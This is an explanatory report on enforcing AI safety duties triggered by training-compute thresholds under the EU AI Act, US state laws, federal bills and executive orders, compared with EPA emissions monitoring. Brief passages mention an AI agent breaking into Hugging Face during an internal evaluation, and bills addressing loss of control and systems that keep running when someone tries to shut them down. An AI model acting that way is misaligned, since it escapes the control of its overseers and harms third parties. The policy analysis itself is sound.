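# Enforcing safety duties attached to large AI training runs

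## What it means to attach a safety duty to a training run

Some laws place extra safety duties on a company once it trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must then notify the European Commission, test the model and work to reduce its risks. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

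To enforce a safety duty attached to a training run, an authority has to find out that the run took place, how much computation it used, and whether the company then did what the law requires. Energy regulators have done comparable work for decades, because many of their rules attach duties to how much electricity a plant can produce or has produced. However, a power plant is much easier to measure than a training run.

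### What happens in a training run

Each model these laws cover consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training is the computation that sets the parameters' values. A training run is one continuous stretch of this computation, from the first step to the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters).

The run starts with pre-training. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the software compares the prediction with the token that came next. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, known as the loss. This cycle repeats over an enormous quantity of text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a fairly small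 language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. That training took about 7.5×10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Developers then refine the pre-trained model. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily in reasoning training, which trains models to work through hard problems in many steps.

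Laws and proposals differ on how much of this computation to count. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run and counts later work by the same company towards the same total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the computation and developers repeat it so often that measuring every round would be a burden. The first reason has since weakened. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that pre-training made up 90–99% of the total when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, but that by 2025 the computation used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

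### Rates and totals

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs a developer uses to train a model. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

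Electricity has the same pair of units. Megawatts measure a plant's installed capacity, which is the most power it can deliver at one time, and megawatt-hours measure the energy it has delivered. In a day, a 100-megawatt plant produces 2,400 megawatt-hours at full output, 600 at a quarter of full output, and none if the operator switches it off, but its capacity is 100 megawatts in all three cases. The plant's utilisation is the share of that capacity the operator uses over a period.

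Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a processor that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running without a pause for a week, it would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP, or about 7.5×10^19 at 40% utilisation. At full speed, a thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while some 53,000 would need a week. The size of a data centre therefore limits how much training could have happened there, but does not show how much did.

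A rule can apply to the speed of computation as well as to the total amount. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting requirement for computing clusters above a certain speed, regardless of how they were used. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set thresholds, and three of those cover both total operations and hardware capacity. One would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the limit on total operations, so the speed cap would also give an authority time to notice the run.

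### Why regulators chose training compute

The argument starts from scaling laws, which describe an observed pattern: a model's loss falls fairly smoothly as developers increase training compute, along with parameters and data. Models with lower loss also tend to be more capable, and a more capable model could do more damage if someone misuses it or if it behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

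Training compute is only loosely related to capability, and capability to risk. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then scores rose sharply at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute jumps like this to the way tests award marks, but a regulator who cares whether a model can do a task at all would be surprised either way. Risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which is determined by training compute. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept that compute is only a crude proxy for risk.

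Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute despite its flaws is largely practical. Companies plan large runs in advance, so they can estimate compute before training begins, whereas they can test capabilities only once a model exists and count users only once it is released. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will, other things being equal, end up with a weaker model. Companies that rent out computing power could confirm a customer's usage without seeing the customer's data or model design. Training also costs more as compute increases. On Heim and Koessler's rather optimistic assumption about rental prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, which leaves most universities and small firms out of scope.

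*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how closely compute tracks capability. It relates the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to roughly 69%. Compute explained only 32% of the differences across all 809 models, but it accounted for 80–90% of performance among the very best. The 80–90% figure comes from comparing two leading models, one from each end of the period, and the compute estimates use a formula suited to pre-training that probably misses much of the later reasoning training.

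The same study shows why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a given modest score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP will therefore still cover frontier models, but it will not cover a growing number of models that match the frontier of a few years earlier.

A capable model can also escape the duty in other ways. Epoch AI points to OpenAI's o1, which scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, probably the model it was built on, scored 48%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not published the figures. Part of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer before answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a developer might reach with 10^24 operations of training what would otherwise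 take 10^26, by having the finished model generate many answers or reason at greater length. Some hazards don't require much compute at all. When researchers redirected MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

These objections count against using training compute to measure danger, but they are weaker against using it as a first filter, the use that several assessments favor. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to determine which safeguards they need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise advises against relying on training compute alone, and Ansari would keep it as a pre-screen. Duties triggered by compute alone should therefore be fairly undemanding and easy to lift, such as a report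 or a round of tests, because they will sometimes apply to harmless models.

### The four parts of a bundled obligation

A duty attached to a training run is an example of what can be called a bundled obligation, a rule that whoever does or builds one thing must also do or build another. It has four parts. The trigger is the fact that brings the duty into force. The attached duty is what the person or company must then do. The evidence lets an authority establish whether the trigger was met and the duty performed. The penalty is the consequence of not performing the duty.

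In the early 2020s, many Chinese provinces applied a rule of this kind to new wind and solar farms. Building a farm triggered a duty to provide battery storage, commonly 10 to 20 megawatts for every 100 megawatts of the farm's capacity. Officials could check compliance by visiting the site. Developers who did not provide the batteries risked being refused approval or a connection to the grid.

Under the AI Act, safety duties apply to a model when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. These duties include notifying the Commission within two weeks, evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The evidence that a model has crossed the threshold is the developer's own estimate of its compute, given to two significant figures with a description of the method. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026)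 reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and to restrict access to a model.

The two rules differ most in the evidence available to enforce them. A wind farm and its batteries stay in place and in view. A training run takes place in a data centre that may be doing several other jobs at the same time, and once it ends, only a file of parameters and whatever records the developer kept remain. The AI Act does give the authority one advantage, because the trigger can be met before the run begins. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run, and the two weeks start once a developer knows that it will cross the compute threshold.

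### What an inspector would have to see

The duties that laws and proposals attach to large runs are mostly of three kinds: reporting, testing and audit. Each calls for different proof.

A developer meets a reporting duty when a document with the required contents reaches the authority on time. An inspector can confirm this without visiting the developer. To check whether the figures are right, the inspector needs records from outside the document, such as those showing how many chips the developer used, for how long and at what utilisation.

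Testing, or evaluation, means finding out what a model can do or how it behaves. The inspector would want to see the tasks, the results and some proof that the developer tested the same model it trained or released. Even if the records are complete, the test may have been poor, because a model can fail a task simply for lack of a better prompt or the right tools. Heim and Koessler argue that a thorough evaluation should use fine-tuning and other enhancements to draw out everything the model can do. The inspector therefore also has to judge how hard the testers tried, and there is no settled standard for that. The Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods, and that it planned to take this into account when enforcing the Act.

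An audit is an independent check of whether the developer did what a rule, or its own policy, requires. An inspector can't rely on a signed audit statement without knowing who chose and paid the auditor, which standard the auditor applied, and which records and staff the auditor could reach. If a developer's policy is to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test, for example, the auditor needs both the test results and the record of what managers decided when they saw them.

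### The questions an enforcer has to answer

Whichever duty is at stake, the authority faces five questions, and the order matters because each one presupposes an answer to the one before.

1. Was there a training run? A developer that notifies the authority settles this itself. If it stays silent, the authority has to discover the run by other means.
2. How large was it? The answer decides whether the trigger was met. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews three jurisdictions, the EU and the United States among them, and concludes that all of them rely on figures from the developers themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking those figures or of confirming that developers have disclosed every relevant run.
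3. Was the duty performed? This is a question about whether the report, test or audit exists.
4. Was it performed well? A late or careless test can satisfy the third question and fail this one.
5. What follows if not? Under the AI Act, a developer that should have notified the Commission and did not may face a fine. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own authority, in which case the developer's duties date back to the moment the model crossed the threshold.

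## What the laws attach to large training runs

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" AI, the usual American term for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU has the AI Act, Congress is considering several bills, and the Trump administration has set up two voluntary arrangements with developers. The table shows where these stood in early December 2026. It also includes Executive Order 14110, because later American laws and bills adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations.

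| Instrument | Trigger | Main duties | When they fall due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data); computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Continuously, including before a planned run | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51, 52 and 55 | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it; other duties throughout the model's life | Duties in force since August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
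| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each released model; report incidents and risks from internal use | At release; within 15 days of discovering an incident; every three months for internal use; yearly review of the framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
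| Illinois SB 315 | Close to California's | Much as in California, plus an independent audit | Much as in California, with audits added | Enacted 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training above 10^26 operations; two higher tiers set by revenue and spending | Release reports and incident reports; framework and audit for large developers; outside assessment of the very largest | At release; after an incident; yearly; continuously for the very largest | In a House committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
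| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Training computation worth over $100 million, and $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report incidents | Continuously; within 15 days of an incident | In a House committee |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Result on a classified test of cyber capability | Give the government early access (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Complete since August 2026, unpublished |
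| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, internal checks, an outside auditor, board oversight (voluntary) | First target dates 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act

Executive Order 14110 came closest to putting a duty on each run. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to keep the federal government informed about that work. It also had to report who held the model's parameters, how it protected them from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, with each report also covering plans for the next six months. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

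The order had a separate requirement for computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days. The government would therefore have known where a reportable run could be done quickly, even if it hadn't heard about the run itself.

The AI Act attaches its duties to models. Article 51 contains the presumption of systemic risk, Article 52 the notification procedure and Article 55 the safety duties. Notification is the duty most closely tied to the training run, because it can fall due before training ends. In its notification, a developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

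The Article 55 duties have no single due date because they last as long as the model does. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, makes the timing somewhat more definite. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a given amount of training compute or a stage of development. This is one of the few provisions in current rules for testing a model during a training run.

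### The state laws

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish, follow and annually review a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

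All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Frontier developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

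*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the thinking behind the law. Legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. In response, California lets developers design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. The law is therefore partly meant to collect information for later laws. The report also discusses design questions that are still open, including which companies the law should cover.

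New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. The amended law instead uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, but keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Illinois differs in requiring independent audits, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

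Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, which combined the 10^26 threshold with heavier duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the chamber's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed".

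### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal proposal on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California, then sorts developers by money. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks before or when it releases the model. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over the model.

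A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It would have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also have to undergo continuing assessment by an independent organisation that the department licenses.

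The company's first framework and first audit would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. If it then starts another run above the threshold, it would not have to write a new framework, because the existing one must already cover each of its frontier models.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This power could apply to a training run in progress. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

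The bill may change considerably. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Developers would have to disclose such work and have it audited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce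 it.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system if the computation used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a covered system slowed or shut down after an incident.

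Other proposals define their targets by what a model can do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to oversee it.

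### The federal framework and the White House accord

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not use a compute threshold either. It tells officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation. Under the accompanying voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the standard. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

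The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

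The executive order expressly denies officials any authority to create a licence or require advance approval, so it is not a licensing scheme in law. Calling it one makes sense only if developers feel unable to refuse to submit their models, and there is some reason to suspect they do. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that the government will pressure AI companies. However, several developers had agreed to government testing before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024 with the federal body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed. Outsiders cannot tell how much choice a developer has while the framework remains secret.

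The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page statement signed by President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

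CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the target dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. An observer could confirm whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord does not require anyone to publish what the auditor finds.

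### Which duties follow from each run

A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations does not necessarily put a duty on every run above it. Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue carries out three such runs in a year. It abandons one, keeps the model from another for its own engineers, and releases the model from the third.

Under Executive Order 14110, the company would have had to report all three, including its plans for them. In California, it would publish a transparency report on the released model. The model its engineers use should appear in the summaries of internal risk, and the framework has to cover it. The abandoned run might not appear in any document the state receives unless an incident occurred. The FRONTIER Act would have much the same effect but would add a yearly audit.

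Under the AI Act, the company would have to notify the Commission about the released model, possibly months before release. It is less clear whether it would have to do so for the other two, because the Act regulates companies that place models on the EU market.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act mostly use compute to determine which companies or models they cover. The duties then fall due when the company releases something, when something goes wrong, or on a set date. This makes enforcement easier in one respect, because an authority needs to establish only once that a company has crossed the threshold and may not need an exact figure for every later run. But it also means that these laws give the authority no running list of training runs to check a developer's statements against.

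### Run, model or company

Attaching the duty to each training run gives the authority early warning. It learns about projects before they produce a model, including those that never reach the public. But developers would have to disclose commercially sensitive plans, and the law would need a firm rule for where one run ends and another begins. Otherwise, a developer could train a model, pause, train it further and report two smaller runs.

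Attaching the duty to a model suits testing, since testers examine models, but it is difficult because developers keep changing their models after release. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to write the detailed criteria.

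Some safety measures belong to the company as a whole. A developer normally uses the same security staff and decision-making procedures for all its models, so auditing them separately for each model would be odd. For this reason, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, that regulation should start from the company. They suggested spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A regulator can read spending from accounts that companies already keep and auditors already check. A spending trigger would also cover a large developer whose most dangerous model needed little training compute.

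Existing laws base their triggers only partly on the company. In California and under the FRONTIER Act, a company's revenue or spending matters only once it has a model above 10^26 operations or has started training one. Even then, the FRONTIER Act's framework needs to cover only the company's frontier models, so its smaller models could fall outside it. A trigger based purely on the company would cover those models, but it would miss a small firm that built something dangerous, perhaps by adapting a model someone else had released.

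### Before, during or after training

Before a run, a developer can estimate its compute but can only guess at what the model will be able to do. The compute estimate is enough for a notification or a security plan, but it is a weak basis for forbidding the run. The Sanders and Casar bill would still stop advanced development at this stage.

During training, a developer can test saved copies of the model, and someone could steal its parameters. The AI Act's duties apply during this period, as does the monitoring promised in the White House accord. Outside inspection is awkward at this stage because the model is still changing, and one week's results may not hold the next.

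Most laws impose duties only at release, when there is a finished model to test and the developer has a commercial reason to complete the paperwork. But a model can do harm before then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal evaluation, an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. As Broadband Breakfast points out, their bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would apparently not have covered it.

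California's law and the FRONTIER Act deal better with harm that a model does before release, because they require large developers to report on risks from internal use. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, a rule that The Decoder observes would favour large, well-funded companies like OpenAI. Such a test would come too late to prevent any harm the model did while its developer was the only user.

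### Compute alone, or compute and money

Adding a revenue test exempts universities and start-ups from the heavier duties. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act's tiers as a way to focus oversight on the largest developers without undermining innovation. Revenue is also easier to verify than training compute, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors.

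Revenue is a poor guide to how much AI a company is building, because a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. A company with $100 million in annual revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would be too small for California's framework duty. It would count as large under the FRONTIER Act, which requires only $50 million in revenue over 36 months and relies mainly on its spending test. A laboratory with no revenue would still escape the upper tiers, however much it spent.

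Whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers a system depends on what its operator earned from it in the previous year, and a new system has no earnings from that year. The law could therefore fail to cover a model when it is least familiar, and so perhaps most dangerous, unless regulators treated it as a new version of an older system.

Another problem with measuring the run itself in dollars is that the law covers fewer runs as computing prices fall, even if nobody amends it. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 operations. If prices halve, it buys about 2.9×10^26. A threshold in FLOP at least doesn't change with prices.

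### When the threshold stops matching the risk

The main objection to a FLOP threshold is that it stays fixed while the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Mertens and colleagues measured a fiftyfold decline over about two and a half years. If a hazardous capability followed the same path, a model that once needed 10^26 operations to train would later need 2×10^24, well below even the EU's threshold. Their figure comes from modest scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, so it is only a rough guide for other capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks.

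A more capable model can use less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released some months earlier. OpenAI has not published the figures for either model. At the time, OpenAI could gain more by expanding reasoning training on a smaller model than by repeating a very large pre-training run. A threshold set between the two totals would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. Epoch AI did not expect this to last, because reasoning training would soon need very large amounts of compute too. Still, a regulator can't assume that each new flagship model will use more training compute than the last.

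Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number is a first filter and that regulators can change it. The strength of this reply depends on the powers each law gives regulators. The AI Act gives the broadest powers. The Commission can amend the threshold in either direction to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It can also designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its capabilities and number of users. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

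The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review its thresholds at least every two years and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, among other things, but the department could only raise them. Raising them makes sense if the aim is to track the leading developers, because their training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold gradually covers ordinary models too. Catching every model that could cause a catastrophe would instead require lower thresholds as algorithms improve, and the department would need Congress to lower them.

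Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by testing for the dangerous capability directly. But the test covers only cyber capability, can't be run until a model is far enough along to be worth testing, and uses a classified threshold. A developer can work out from its own records whether a training run will pass 10^26 operations, but not whether the National Security Agency will designate its model. A mandatory version of the test would therefore need a simpler way for developers to know when to come forward. Training compute is the obvious candidate, provided that officials can lower the compute threshold as well as raise it.

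## How energy regulators monitor duties tied to capacity and output

Energy regulators also have to choose triggers, but they can usually measure them. In the United States, for example, the Acid Rain Program counts pollution from power plants, and renewable energy certificates count clean electricity. The PJM capacity market pays generators to be available when power runs short. The Renewable Fuel Standard counts gallons of biofuel, and fraudsters sold well over a hundred million false credits under it before the government tightened its checks.

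### Measuring pollution in the Acid Rain Program

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990, mainly to cut sulphur dioxide, which comes from burning coal and oil and makes rain acidic. The program covers generating units that burn fossil fuel and serve a generator larger than 25 megawatts. Coverage therefore depends on installed capacity, which an official can check by looking at the equipment.

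For each ton of sulphur dioxide a power plant emits in a year, its owner must surrender one tradable permit, called an allowance, to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA caps total emissions by limiting the number of allowances. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that plants must measure their emissions continuously because the system works only if a ton at one plant equals a ton at another.

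A continuous emission monitoring system measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the chimney gas and the gas's flow rate. Software uses both to calculate the plant's hourly emissions. Owners of gas- and oil-fired units can instead measure how much fuel they burn and its sulphur content, and some units with very low emissions can use simpler estimates.

These cheaper methods leave little pollution unmeasured. EPA's *Emission Controls and Monitoring* (2024) reports that in 2023 only 16.4% of units in a related programme, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, used continuous monitors for sulphur dioxide. But those units included every coal-fired unit, and their monitors measured 99% of the programme's sulphur dioxide emissions.

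The owner has to keep proving that the monitor is accurate. According to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), the operator tests the monitor's calibration every day against a known value. The reading may normally be off by no more than 5% of the monitor's span, which is roughly its full scale. Every quarter, the operator also checks the monitor at several concentrations.

Once or twice a year, testers also carry out a relative accuracy test audit. They sample the chimney gas using a separate, EPA-specified reference method and compare their results with the monitor's. If the two agree to within 7.5%, the next audit is due in a year instead of six months, so an owner saves money by keeping the monitor accurate. If the monitor tends to read low, the owner has to scale its readings up.

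Each quarter, software also compares the measured flow of gas up the chimney with the power the unit was generating, and flags a problem if the ratio has moved too far from its value at the last accuracy audit. For a unit of 60 megawatts or more, the limit is 10% or 15%, depending on whether the owner has corrected the readings for bias. An owner who tampered with the flow monitor would also have to falsify the plant's electricity figures, and the grid operator has its own record of the plant's output.

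Some plants are harder to measure because a unit covered by the program shares a chimney with one that is not. The owner can put monitors in the separate ducts, or measure the uncovered unit and subtract its emissions from the total. If the owner does neither, the simplest option is to attribute all the emissions to the covered unit. The rules are similarly strict about bypass chimneys, which let gas escape without passing through the plant's pollution controls. If a bypass has no monitor, the owner generally has to report, for every hour it is in use, the highest sulphur dioxide concentration the plant could produce.

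### Reporting and inspection

The plant sends its hourly data to the EPA within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and a named representative certifies that the data are complete and accurate. Software checks the file before the plant submits it. A serious error keeps the data out of the official database until an EPA analyst and the plant resolve it. The EPA later publishes the data, so competitors and campaigners can examine them too.

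Another program searches the data for signs of trouble, such as monitors that keep failing their calibration tests, to help officials decide which plants to visit. State and local agencies carry out most of the visits. In the simplest visits, inspectors look at the equipment and records and watch a daily calibration. In the most thorough, they run an accuracy test themselves, but not every agency has the equipment or expertise.

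The EPA's physical checks on emissions monitoring systems may be weaker than its data screening. *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found the screening effective but concluded that the EPA could do more to verify how the monitoring systems performed.

Continuous measurement also prevents owners from cutting emissions only while they are being measured. The EPA also uses air-quality monitors outside plants, some of which sample only at set times. EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) warned that some sites may be underreporting pollution. According to E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*, the EPA had posted the sampling schedule online, so companies could adjust their emissions to fit it. The auditors found no evidence of deliberate evasion at any particular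 site, but they cited an earlier case in which an unnamed Texas entity used data from the state to change its emission patterns and lower the readings at a nearby monitor.

### When a monitor fails

A plant's owner must report emissions for every hour the unit runs, even when a monitor breaks down. The owner can measure those hours with an approved backup monitor or the EPA's reference method, but many plants have no backup and the reference method is expensive. An owner who uses neither must report a substitute value.

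*Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, a rule published online in the government's eCFR, bases the substitute value for missing readings on how long the gap lasts and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of operating hours in which it gives valid data. If availability is at least 95% and the gap lasts no more than 24 hours, the owner uses the average of the readings just before and just after the gap, which is probably close to the true value. The substitute value rises if the gap is longer or the monitor is less reliable.

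Suppose a coal plant's sulphur dioxide monitor fails for 48 hours while the plant keeps running. The monitor reads 400 parts per million both before and after the failure. At this plant's steady gas flow, that concentration equals 2 tons an hour, so the plant probably emits about 96 tons during the gap. In the previous 720 hours of valid data, 10% of readings were above 500 parts per million, 5% were above 560 and the highest was 700. The highest concentration the plant could produce is 2,000 parts per million. The table shows what the owner would have to report, assuming the monitor's availability stays within the same band throughout the gap.

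| Monitor's availability | Substitute value for a 48-hour gap | Concentration (parts per million) | Tons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Level exceeded by 10% of recent readings | 500 | 120 |
| 90% to just under 95% | Level exceeded by 5% of recent readings | 560 | 134 |
| 80% to just under 90% | Highest recent reading | 700 | 168 |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | 2,000 | 480 |

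An owner with the least reliable monitor has to surrender 480 allowances for about 96 tons of actual pollution. The owner surrenders fewer if the plant has a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the gas, and the owner can show that it worked properly during the gap in readings. A missed accuracy test can cost as much as a breakdown, because readings taken after the test's deadline are invalid and the owner has to replace them with substitute values.

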